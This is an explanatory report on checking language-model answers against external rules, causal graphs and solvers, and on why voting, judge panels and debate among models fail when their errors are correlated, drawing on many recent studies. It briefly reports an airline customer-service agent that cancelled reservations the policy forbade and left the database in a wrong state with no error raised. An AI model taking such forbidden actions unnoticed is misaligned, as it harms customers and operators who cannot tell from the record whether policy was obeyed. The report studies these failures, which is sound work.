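# Verifying language model outputs against external structural or causal constraints

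## What it means to check an answer against an external constraint

Verification against external constraints is a family of methods that test a large language model's answer against a condition from outside the model, such as a rule of logic, a diagram of causes and effects, the output of an equation solver or the contents of a database. The methods are used to decide whether a person or a program may rely on the answer. A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next, and it answers a question by making these predictions one after another. The process usually includes some randomness, so asking the same question several times yields several answers, nearly all of them fluent and some of them wrong. Much of the recent work concerns agents, systems in which the model's output triggers actions such as cancelling a booking or paying out money.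 He, Desai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Soteria* that many of these actions are difficult or impossible to reverse.

The field has no settled vocabulary, so this report uses the following definitions. A *candidate* is an answer, plan, expression or action that a model has proposed but that has not yet been accepted. The candidates sampled for one problem form the *candidate pool*. A *constraint* is a condition that a correct answer must satisfy, stated so that a program can test it. A *checker*, which many papers call a verifier, is the procedure that runs the test. A *selector* is any rule that picks one candidate from the pool, whether by vote, score or check.

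### From question to action

The basic pipeline has three stages. The model generates one or more candidates, a checker tests them or a selector chooses among them, and the agent then uses a candidate, tries again or abstains, for instance by passing the case to a person. Planning researchers have long called this generate-and-test. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a division of labour in which the model proposes steps and the control system around it decides whether to commit, verify, branch, roll back or abstain.

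After a failed check, a model can use feedback to revise its answer instead of sampling a new one blindly. In Soteria, which He and colleagues built, the model drafts a whole plan before the agent uses any tools. If the plan fails a check, the model receives a diagnosis of the fault and has a fixed number of attempts to repair it. If no version passes every check, the agent proceeds with the strongest partly verified plan, while a monitor inspects each tool call and blocks any that would break a rule.

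### A refund request

In an invented example, a passenger asks an airline's AI agent to refund a "Saver" ticket that she bought three days ago for $240. The written fare rule allows refunds on Saver tickets only within 24 hours of purchase; after that, the airline may issue a credit for the price paid. The agent samples eight candidate responses. Five refund $240 to her card, two decline the request, and one declines the refund but issues a credit of $420, swapping two digits of the price.

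Ranking by fluency means keeping the text to which the model gives the highest probability. A courteous refund message could easily rank first because it resembles many other customer-service messages. Miya (2025), in *Eidoku*, argues that likelihood measures how well a text matches what the model has learned, not whether it fits the facts in the context. If the context establishes only that A leads to B and B leads to C, "A is a fish" can still receive a moderate probability because its form is familiar. Miya's experiments use a small, purpose-built diagnostic dataset, so they show that such errors exist but not how common they are.

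The refund is the answer in five of the eight samples, so it wins the vote. This method, called self-consistency, returns the model's most frequent answer and shows the airline which answer the model tends to give. If the model has misread the fare rule the same way each time, taking eighty samples instead of eight will produce the same majority answer.

A rule check reads the purchase time from the booking record, finds that 72 hours have passed and rejects all five refunds, giving the 24-hour limit as the reason. It does not use the wording or the count. It also catches the $420 credit only if the programmer encoded the part of the rule about credits. A plain refusal and a refusal with a $240 credit both satisfy the rule, and the check does not rank them. The set of all answers to a question that satisfy the constraint is the question's *validity class*, a term that *When Many Answers Are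 Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) uses for causal questions.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a public test suite for customer-service agents. The suite's cancellation tool may confirm that a reservation exists and then cancel it, even when the airline's policy forbids the cancellation. With gpt-4o-mini, a small and now dated model, 78% of the observed failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool raising an error. The agent succeeded on 29.6% of single attempts, but it succeeded five times out of five on only 8.0% of tasks. More sampling would raise the odds that at least one run obeys the policy. In deployment, though, the agent runs once, and the operator can't tell from the record of that run whether it obeyed the policy.

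Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that accuracy is an average over many outputs, so even 99.9% accuracy doesn't establish that a particular output is right. They recommend symbolic checks when hard constraints can be stated, checking an answer is much easier than finding one, and a violation does real damage. Refunds meet all three conditions, while a request for a moving condolence letter meets hardly any.

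### Formal, structural and causal constraints

A *formal constraint* concerns logic, types or proofs. In a finished Sudoku, for example, no row may contain the same digit twice. Kong et al. chose Sudoku for their argument because a program can check a filled grid quickly, even though finding the solution may take an exponentially long search. He et al. also expressed airline policy as a formal constraint. Every call that cancels a reservation must come after a call confirming that the passenger has not yet flown any part of that reservation.

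A *structural constraint* states how the parts of an answer or a model must relate to one another. For example, a larger budget cannot make a company's best achievable plan worse, because every old plan is still available. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, apply tests of this sort to mathematical planning models that a language model has written from a description in words. The tests do not require the right answer to the planning problem, because a model whose results get worse when resources increase is faulty whatever that answer is.

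A *causal constraint* concerns what an intervention can change. If age influences both who takes a drug and who has high blood pressure, an estimate of the drug's effect on blood pressure must account for age. Vaidya and colleagues test for this with a *causal graph*, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which.

These kinds overlap. The causal test is an ordinary computation on a graph, so in that sense it is as formal as the Sudoku test. The constraints differ in how they can be wrong. The rules of Sudoku define the game, so they cannot be false. An arrow in a causal graph is a claim about the world, and a checker that works perfectly on a mistaken graph will approve mistaken answers. The fare rule falls between the two, because the airline has the authority to make it but a programmer may encode it badly.

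### Two directions of soundness

A checker can offer two different guarantees. *Sound acceptance* means that whatever the checker accepts does satisfy the constraint. *Sound rejection* means that whatever it rejects does violate the constraint. With V for the validity class and x for a candidate:

- sound acceptance: if the checker accepts x, then x is in V;
- sound rejection: if the checker rejects x, then x is not in V.

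Never accepting a bad candidate and never rejecting a good one are separate properties, and neither implies the other. A checker can trivially achieve the first by rejecting everything, or the second by accepting everything. Some checkers do reject everything in practice. In *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models write checkers for agent tasks, between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's wrongful rejections came from checkers that had rejected every test case they received, good or bad.

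Papers use "soundness" for guarantees about accepted answers and for guarantees about rejected ones. Vaidya and colleagues prove the first kind: given a correct causal graph and correct, nonzero data probabilities, an answer that receives their strictest certificate is right about whether an effect exceeds a stated threshold. Li and Hai call a test sound when every faithful model passes it, so a failure proves a fault, but they acknowledge that a pass proves nothing. Their tests flagged none of the faithful models and caught 56.1% of the core formulation errors. A reader who assumed Vaidya and colleagues' meaning would wrongly trust the 43.9% that the tests missed.

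Confusion over the word "sound" is older than language models. Lecture slides on program analysis by Yannis Smaragdakis of the University of Athens define an analysis as sound if what it claims implies the truth. Soundness therefore rules out false alarms when the claim is "this program has a bug", and missed errors when the claim is "this program is free of type errors". Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute calls a tool sound if it raises no false alarms, whereas Electronic Design's *What's the Difference Between Sound and Unsound Static Analysis?* uses the word for tools that report every possible bug and warns about the rival usage.

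Some papers also weaken the guarantee to a probability. *Trust but Verify* (2026) defines soundness through repeated questioning. If a false claim slips through one round with probability at most q, it survives T rounds with probability at most q to the power T, or about 3% for five rounds at q = 0.5. According to the paper, a language model asking the questions may not meet the conditions for this bound when the subject is near the limit of its competence. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, report soundness above 99% for a commercial Amazon service that checks statements against written policies. That figure is a rate measured on benchmarks, so it does not guarantee a correct result for any individual statement.

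Soundness is usually paired with *completeness*. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (2026) describes a checker that looks for derivations linking one causal expression to another. In that paper, soundness means every equivalence the checker establishes is valid, and completeness means it finds every equivalence that exists.

### Three meanings of coverage

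"Coverage" is just as ambiguous. *Constraint coverage* is the share of possible errors in an answer that the stated constraints can detect. Suppose the airline's programmer encoded the 24-hour limit but forgot the clause about credits. The $420 credit would pass even though the checker correctly applied every constraint it was given. To guard against such gaps, He et al. go through the policy clause by clause and make sure that each rule about a state-changing action has at least one formal counterpart if a record of tool calls could reveal a breach. This review can find clauses that the programmer left out, but not hazards that the policy itself omits.

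*Candidate coverage* is the probability that the pool holds at least one correct candidate. If each sample is independently correct with probability ρ, a pool of K samples contains a correct one with probability 1 − (1 − ρ)^K. A model that handles the refund request properly one time in four therefore has a 90% chance of doing so at least once in eight tries. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) popularized this use of the term. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the coverage of a small Llama 3 model rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, choosing the final answer by majority vote or with a reward model (a model trained to score answers) improved accuracy at most from 40.50% to 41.41%, because these methods mostly failed to pick out the right answers in the pool. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found a similar gap at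 a much smaller scale. On its easy and medium problems, a base model's single default answer was right 51.81% of the time, while a pool of 16 contained a right answer for 89.90% of them. When ρ is close to zero, however, extra samples hardly help, and a good checker can at most reject the whole pool.

*Decided share* is the share of candidates on which the checker reaches a verdict. The checker cannot run the 24-hour test, for example, if the booking record lacks a purchase time. The prompts in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) ask separately whether a model can verify an answer and whether it can refute it, so "cannot verify" together with "cannot refute" amounts to no verdict. Every system needs a policy for such cases. Reddy and colleagues let a tool call proceed when the checking code crashes, which keeps a programming fault from blocking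 legitimate customers but also means that the call is executed unchecked.

### When a check counts as external

A check is external only if its result does not depend on the judgment of the model being checked. Asking a model whether it is sure of its answer does not qualify, and such self-review can be unreliable. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models reviewed their own answers to questions about medical images and were worse at judging the wrong answers, which are the ones a check needs to catch. The odds of a mistaken verdict were 56.2 times higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

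Cai and colleagues compared self-correction with feedback from a reliable outside checker, using published results for GPT-4, a model from 2023. On graph colouring, self-correction lowered success from 16% to 2%, while the outside checker raised it to 38%. On Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, self-correction raised success from 40% to 55%, and the outside checker raised it to 87%. Self-review can therefore help, and newer models may do it better, but it doesn't protect against a misconception that the author and the reviewer share. Peer review, in which other language models do the scoring, doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because those models may have the same misconception.

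A test run in ordinary code is not external either if the model supplies the constraint. When Vaidya and colleagues have no ready-made causal graph, the model derives one from the question's text for each candidate answer, and the checker scores the candidate against that graph. A candidate whose graph omits an important arrow can therefore still get a perfect score.

Many real systems combine strong and weak checks. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, rank checks by whether passing one entails that the claim is true and by how hard it is to pass without being right. Proof-checking software ranks highest and a model's own opinion lowest. They stress that the ranking applies to individual checks, not whole systems. For example, a theorem-proving program can earn the highest grade for its proof and a low one for the step in which a model translated the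 original question into formal language.

Systems differ in how much they rely on a model. Reddy and colleagues use small Python predicates that read the proposed call and the database without using a model. In *NOMOS* (2026), a model extracts rules from a written policy once, and the resulting gate then decides each proposed call in about three microseconds without using a model again. In the system by He and colleagues, a model drafts the rules and people validate them. The Amazon service uses models to translate both the policy and the statements it checks, then uses logic to reach the verdict. Miya's checker relies more on a model, since one part of its score comes from a neural network that estimates whether one sentence follows from another.

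In each of these designs, an error can enter through the part that the constraint does not check. Kong and colleagues describe NeurASP, a program in which a neural network reads pictures of digits and a logic solver completes the Sudoku. NeurASP satisfied every constraint in every puzzle, given the digits as the network read them. If the network misreads a 1 as a 7 and the altered grid still has a solution, the solver will solve the wrong puzzle without violating any constraint.

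## What agreement between samples and models can and cannot show

Writing a constraint takes work, and for many questions nobody has written one. Counting how many answers agree is much less work, so agreement is a popular substitute. The reliability of a majority answer depends on how the models' errors are distributed.

### Four procedures

Self-consistency uses a single model. A program sends it the same prompt N times, with the sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) above zero. Each run produces a chain of reasoning and a final answer without access to the other runs. The program extracts the final answers, ignores the reasoning and returns the answer with the highest count:

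ŷ = argmax_y Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = y]

Here the bracket equals 1 if run i gave the answer y and 0 otherwise. The experiments in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) drew 40 samples per question and improved arithmetic accuracy for all four models tested. According to a survey, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 56.5% with one chain of reasoning to 74.4% with 40 chains.

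In peer review, models evaluate one another's work. *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (Zhan, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) applies this to medical questions. Each model first answers alone. The other models then receive the question, the full reasoning and the answer, but no answer key, and give a score from 0 to 5 with a short justification. A program combines the scores, for instance by averaging them, and returns the answer with the highest-scoring reasoning. About 15% of cases ended in a tie, which the program broke by choosing the response that came first.

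Debate also begins with independent answers. In each later round, every agent receives the question and the previous answers of some or all of the other agents, then answers again. After a fixed number of rounds, a program takes a majority vote over the latest answers. In the comparisons in *Trust but Verify*, three agents debating for two rounds needed nine model calls per question, one more than self-consistency with eight samples.

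The judges on a panel usually evaluate existing answers instead of writing their own. Each judge receives the question with one candidate answer, or two to compare, and returns a verdict. A program counts the verdicts and returns the majority verdict. For the airline's refund request, self-consistency would count the samples that propose a refund, whereas a panel would count the judges that approve of it. None of these procedures uses the fare rule unless someone puts it in the prompt, and even then the models interpret it themselves.

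### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose that five voters each answer a yes/no question correctly 60% of the time and that their errors are independent. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 68%

If 25 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 85% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as the group grows. This is the Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785. But if five such voters always give the same answer, the majority is right 60% of the time, as often as one voter alone. If five independent voters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right about 32% of the time, less often than any one of them.

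Voting works more easily when a question has many possible answers, because the right one needs only more votes than any other. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time, the right answer will win a large enough vote. If one wrong answer instead gets 40% of the samples, more sampling only makes the wrong result more certain. This assumes that each question has one right answer, since several valid answers can split the vote.

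Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made the point precise. Let Δ be the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of its closest rival, and let K be the number of possible answers. With N > K/Δ² independent voters, the vote returns the right answer with probability at least

1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²).

For any positive gap, this bound tends to 1 as N grows. It is loose for small groups. With four options and a gap of ten percentage points, it applies only to groups of more than 400 voters, so the paper includes a separate result for small N. The more important limitation is that the theorem assumes the right answer is already the most probable one, which no number of votes can establish.

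Choi and colleagues also modelled debate. In their model, each agent assigns points to every possible answer and chooses one at random, with probability proportional to its points. After reading the others' answers, it adds one point to an answer for each agent that gave it. If every agent starts with 60% of its points on the right answer, the answers it reads will be right 60% of the time on average, so its expected share after the update is still 60%. The share may drift up or down in any one debate, but its average does not change, which makes it what mathematicians call a martingale. The model leaves out persuasion, because its agents count answers and ignore the arguments for them.

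The experiments mostly agreed with the model. On GSM8K, a vote among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy from 87.1% to 94.0%, and a vote among five copies of Llama 3.1-8B raised it from 73.9% to 87.3%. When all five Qwen agents debated, they reached 88.7% after two rounds and 83.3% after five. Over seven benchmarks, Qwen averaged 72.1% alone, 76.9% with a vote and 73.8% with the best form of debate. Debate beat voting in some cases, such as medical and commonsense questions with Qwen. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) similarly reports that voting rules improved results by 13.2% on reasoning tasks, while rules that make agents refine their answers towards a consensus did better on knowledge tasks, by 2.8%.

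### How far models share their errors

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far a real panel falls short of independence. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer. For every two judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 1 if they always err on the same items and 0 if an error by one is no guide to an error by the other. The average correlation φ was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts a panel of k judges into a number of effective independent votes:

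n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding judges with the same average correlation cannot raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error patterns but voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. When all nine real judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% if their votes had been independent.

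Kohli tried several remedies, but the stable methods of weighting votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. Using judges from different companies hardly helped, since the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the "errors" may be defensible readings, because the sample deliberately included sentences on which people disagree. But even where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel had only 2.7 effective votes. In a separate test, the judges chose the better of two responses written by other models, which is closer to what panels do in practice. The panel scored 92.7% on this test, below its best member's 95.5%, and had 2.0 effective votes.

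Models that fail on the same question don't necessarily give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Kohli notes that the study covered more than 350 models and that the rate reached 60% on some benchmarks. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also between more accurate models. A panel of the best models available may therefore tend to agree on wrong answers. Part of the overlap could be harmless, since some wrong answers are nearly right and good models may tend to choose those.

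Switching to another type of judge may not make the errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared prompted language models with decision models, another kind of automated judge, and found that errors were correlated across the two. The correlation persisted in each vendor's higher-tier products. Possible causes include overly literal reading, unwritten conventions, similar training and disagreement among the human raters, but the data could not separate them.

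### A test of five aggregation rules

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, asked whether any way of combining answers makes up for shared errors when there is no checker. They used five open models from three families, ranging from Gemma-3-4B to Qwen3-235B, and drew 25 answers from each model, or 125 votes per question when pooled. Every question had two possible answers. The set comprised 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 100 each from BoolQ (factual questions), Com2Sense (common sense) and a new collection of forecasts about events after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The researchers compared five rules:

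- a majority vote;
- the single answer with the highest self-reported confidence;
- a vote weighted by self-reported confidence;
- a vote weighted by how popular the model expected its answer to be;
- the "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks the answer that received more votes than the respondents predicted.

The last rule comes from research on human crowds. If people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, perhaps 80% will say yes. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg also expect most others to get it wrong, so the group might predict, on average, that 92% will say yes. "No" then gets 20% of the votes against a predicted 8%, so the rule correctly selects it. This works only if some respondents know both the correct answer and the common mistake.

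None of the rules consistently beat a single sample. On BoolQ, a majority vote raised GPT-oss-20B from 74.0% to 79.9% but left Qwen3-235B at 69.9%. On the forecasts, every method stayed close to 50%. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the models' individual answers were right only 10% to 28% of the time, far below chance, so the majority was usually wrong too. Choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular rule's answer was right 80% of the time on those questions, but no better than chance on the other benchmarks. Self-reported confidence correlated with expected agreement almost as strongly as with accuracy, so weighting by confidence mostly favoured the common answer.

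To test whether shared knowledge explained the agreement, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and made the models respond to each with A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, but some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, with correlations as high as 0.35. Shared facts cannot explain that, although the control doesn't show how much of the agreement on real questions has the same origin. More random sampling did not produce independent opinions either. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed a model's most frequent answer on only 2.9% of the benchmark questions.

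The researchers then took 200 samples for each of 128 problems from two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and the harder AIME, and examined the problems where the most frequent answer was wrong. That answer accounted for 65–87% of all wrong responses on MATH and 20–63% on AIME. When several models failed the same MATH problem, they gave the same wrong answer in 53% of cases. The two ranges overstate how much errors cluster in mathematics generally, because they include only problems where a wrong answer was the most frequent.

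Small samples limit what the main result can show. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval around a typical BoolQ score spans about 16 percentage points, so the experiment could easily miss a useful gain of five points. It also included none of the leading closed models. The Com2Sense figures look odd. GPT-oss-20B's individual answers were right 62.5% of the time, but its majority answer was right on only 38.9% of questions. That is possible only if, on the questions where the majority was wrong, at least 38% of its answers were right on average. Majorities that narrow should often change between temperatures, but only 1.5% of those on that benchmark changed.

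Denisov-Blanch and colleagues regard two-option questions as the most favourable setting for voting. These questions make the five rules easy to compare, but in one respect they are the least favourable setting, because every wrong vote goes to the same answer. If a model is right 30% of the time, the correct answer can win a vote on an open numerical question but will almost always lose one on a yes/no question. The experiment is good evidence against trusting majorities on hard binary questions, but much weaker evidence about open-ended ones.

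### Why voting works in mathematics

*Consensus is Not Verification* attributes the success of aggregation in mathematics to verifiers that filter out wrong answers. However, two studies report that majority voting improved accuracy on GSM8K without a verifier. Choi and colleagues took the most common of five answers and used the answer key only for grading. Accuracy rose by 7 points for one model and 13 for the other. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, report that self-consistency raised accuracy from 74.2% to 80.8%.

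The claim rests on a confusion between being able to check an answer and having checked it. Voting works on much of mathematics because the right answer is usually the most frequent one, which is a condition of Choi and colleagues' theorem. Data from Denisov-Blanch and colleagues fit this explanation, since the most frequent answer was right on at least 74% of the MATH problems for every model. Sampling with a real checker is a different method and can solve more problems, because it can pick out the rare right answers that voting missed in *Large Language Monkeys*.

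Denisov-Blanch and colleagues add that once models converge on a wrong answer, a verifier has no correct answer to find. That holds only if every sample is wrong. If 70% of samples contain the same mistake and 2% are right, majority voting fails, but a sound checker can still find a right one. A lay summary of what seems to be the same study, under the newer title *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, claims only that agreement among AI systems does not prove an answer is true. The experiments support this narrower claim better.

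### When a jury of different models helps

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found that agreement between different models can be a strong signal that an answer is correct. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. A panel of models from several developers, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then each solved the problem once, without seeing the candidates or one another's work. The panel's most common answer determined which candidate to return. Liu compared this jury with self-consistency, a model scoring its own candidates, and four trained verifiers, two of them process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Every method chose from the same pool, so none could benefit from better candidates.

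| Accuracy of the selected answer | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Model scoring its own candidates | 93.2% | 30.0% | 26.3% |
| Two process reward models | 92.8%, 94.6% | 33.3%, 50.0% | 29.3%, 32.3% |
| Other two trained verifiers | 93.6%, 95.6% | 33.3%, 56.7% | 26.8%, 30.3% |
| Cross-model jury | 96.6% | 56.7% | 35.9% |
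| Best possible choice from the pool | 98.6% | 56.7% | 53.0% |

On MATH-500, the jury's lead was statistically significant over both process reward models but not over the strongest trained verifier. On GPQA, its lead over the larger process reward model was within noise. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

The jury also had an advantage over reward models because its members solve the problem themselves. A four-model panel answering AIME 2024 directly reached 70.0%, while Qwen3-235B reached 43.3% by voting over 32 of its own samples. Part of the benefit may have come from consulting better solvers. To control for this, Liu compared panels matched for size and average accuracy. Panels of distinct models still beat a single resampled model by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, or about four or five problems.

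These results may seem to contradict Kohli, especially as the correlation between errors was higher in Liu's cross-developer panels (0.47) than among Kohli's judges (0.39). The difference lies in what happens after models fail together. Liu's formula for M models separates the two factors:

P(all agree on one wrong answer) = P(all M are wrong) × s^M

Here s is the probability that a model, when wrong, gives the wrong answer that the other models also tend to give. If four models all fail on the same 20% of questions and s is 0.5, they all give that answer on 1.25% of questions. On yes/no questions, s is 1 because only one wrong answer is possible, so the figure is 20%.

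Liu's measurements follow this pattern. The whole panel gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 70.2% of the time on MMLU-Pro. It was unanimous on 85% of MATH-500 problems. In some of the unanimous GPQA errors, every model had applied the same convention, such as reporting a quantity in the textbook's default unit. A checker that tests the units would catch that mistake, but adding another model that follows the same convention would not.

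### When reading the arguments helps

Peer review and debate use information that a vote discards. In the medical study by Zhan and colleagues, the best combination of models averaged 82.0% over three benchmarks, against 77.7% for the best single model and about 79% for the best vote. The researchers tried every combination and chose the best by its test results, which biases the 82.0% upward. Using all five models avoids that problem, and peer review still beat voting by 81.4% to 75.4%. The difference was clearest on the US medical licensing exam, at 81.7% to 71.9%.

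Much of this advantage could come from the uneven quality of the models, which had between 7 and 20 billion parameters. The weakest answered only 43.7% of questions correctly, yet its vote counted as much as the best model's, and the five-model vote did worse than the best model alone. Scoring can keep a poor answer from winning even when it is common. The reviewers also scored answers for correctness as well as reasoning quality, so the experiment doesn't show that they could recognise a sound argument for an answer they would have rejected.

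Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, worked out what any such method must do to beat a vote. They define *recoverable headroom* as the share of questions on which the majority is wrong but at least one agent proposed the right answer. The gain over voting is then

gain = headroom × recovery rate + (share with no right proposal) × discovery rate − (share the vote gets right) × damage rate.

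Suppose the vote is right on 70% of questions. On another 15%, the headroom, the vote is wrong but at least one agent proposes the right answer. On the remaining 15%, no agent does. If a debate corrects 40% of the headroom, finds the right answer to 10% of the questions where no agent had proposed it, and spoils 5% of the vote's right answers, accuracy rises by 6 + 1.5 − 3.5 = 4 percentage points. If it spoiled 11% of the vote's right answers instead, accuracy would fall by 0.2 points.

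Results from Yang and colleagues show how much the damage term matters. On GSM8K questions where the majority was wrong and a minority was right, an LLM judge recovered only 6.7% of the right answers, and it overturned 10.4% of the majorities that were right. Their method, AgentAuditor, merges matching steps from several solutions into a tree and has a model compare the arguments where the solutions diverge. It recovered 65.4% of the right minority answers and overturned 2.7% of the right majorities. Across four agent systems and four benchmarks, it beat voting by about 3.2 points on average. The auditor is itself a language model, trained on solutions with known answers, so it can still miss a plausible fallacy.

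Zhao and colleagues compared debate among four agents with a vote over 20 samples. With Qwen3-4B, ordinary debate averaged 74.8% across eight test sets and voting averaged 71.6%. With OLMo-3-7B, the averages were 60.1% and 58.2%. Excluding a single set of 60 questions on moral topics cuts debate's lead with Qwen from 3.2 points to 0.8. With OLMo, voting scored higher on both mathematics sets. Choosing agents whose proposals complemented one another raised debate's average to 76.2% with Qwen and 61.5% with OLMo.

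Zhao and colleagues also ran controls that bear on the martingale argument. The same final decision step scored 76.5% on the initial proposals and 78.5% on those from round three of debate, so the exchange added about two points. In another test, they removed all stated answers from the arguments, and the models still leaned more towards the right answer after reading a correct argument than after an incorrect one of equal length. These agents were therefore doing more than counting answers. Zhao and colleagues caution that debate is not generally better than voting, because it can discard good minority answers.

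Models can also reach agreement through cross-examination. In *Trust but Verify*, one model breaks its answer into small claims and a second model challenges the weakest of them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the second model accepted 77% of answers without revision. Those answers were right 84.2% of the time, about 30 percentage points more often than the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, that difference vanished or reversed for weaker pairs of models, in which the second model lacked the necessary knowledge.

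### Debate can hide the errors that a check would catch

Even when debate leaves accuracy nearly unchanged, it can make errors harder to find. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from different providers judge whether computer programs were correct. The models first voted blind, then voted in three further rounds after seeing each other's verdicts and up to 400 characters of reasoning from each judge. Among the 291 programs with usable responses in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of debate and 99.3% after three. Accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the debate, 16 of the panel's 24 wrong decisions had split votes, so a user could have known to check them more closely. After three rounds, the panel made 22 wrong decisions, all unanimous.

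Persuasion explains little of the rise in unanimity. When the judges reconsidered their verdicts with no information about their peers, unanimity rose 79.6% as much as it did in the full debate. Showing them their peers' real verdicts without any reasoning produced 91.5% of the rise. When Shu showed them random verdicts with stock justifications, 89.5% of the judges who changed their verdicts moved towards the random majority.

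Shu then added an external check, which ran each program on a fixed 20% of the benchmark's tests. The result replaced one judge's vote, so it could change the outcome only where the judges had split four to three. Shu tried replacing each of the seven judges in turn for every program, making 2,037 replacements in total. Before debate, the check changed eight outcomes across two programs, and every change corrected the panel. After one round of debate, it changed none.

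The benefit that debate removed was small in this sample, but the sample favoured easy cases. Shu started with 600 programs and dropped more than half because at least one judge's response was unreadable. One judge caused most of these failures, which were disproportionately on contested programs. In the original set, the blind panel split four to three on 98 programs. It was right on 65.3% of those and 85.5% of the rest, so blind disagreement helped locate the errors.

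The check lost its influence because it counted as one vote among seven, but it doesn't have to be treated as a vote. Shu defined a correct program as one that passes the full test suite, so a program that fails any of the selected tests is incorrect, and a failure could safely overrule even a unanimous panel. A pass guarantees much less, because the other 80% of the tests may still expose a bug. When Shu let the check overrule the debated verdicts in both directions, only one change in three was right, and the wrong changes must have come from passes. If an operator can run the check on only some of the candidates, the judges' blind votes are a better guide to which ones to check than their verdicts after debate.

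## Checking an answer against a causal graph

Shu's external check could correct a panel of judges because anyone can run a program and see whether it passes a test. No one can check an answer about cause and effect this way, because the same patient can't both take a treatment and go without it. A checker can still test whether the method behind an answer is valid under stated causal assumptions, which a causal graph records compactly.

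### Causal graphs and confounders

The arrows in a causal graph stand for direct influences. If no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself, the graph is a *directed acyclic graph*, or DAG. The computer scientist Judea Pearl points out in *Causal inference in statistics* that the assumptions lie in the missing arrows. A missing arrow is a claim that there is no direct influence, whereas an arrow means only that there may be one.

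Take an invented hospital that records the severity of an illness (Z, where 1 means severe), whether the patient received a treatment (X) and whether the patient recovered (Y). Half the patients are severely ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The graph has three arrows: Z→X, because severity affects who gets the treatment; Z→Y, because it affects who recovers; and X→Y, because the treatment may work. Among 1,000 patients, the numbers are:

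| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Severe cases | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| All patients | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

Overall, treated patients recovered less often than untreated ones, by 14 percentage points. But they recovered more often among both mild and severe cases, by 10 points in each group. The overall comparison is misleading because 80% of the treated patients were severely ill, against 20% of the untreated ones. Severity is a *confounder*, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) discusses this kind of reversal. A larger sample would not remove the reversal, because the percentages would stay the same.

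The *average treatment effect* (ATE) is the difference between the recovery rate if everyone received the treatment and the rate if nobody did:

ATE = E[Y | do(X=1)] − E[Y | do(X=0)]

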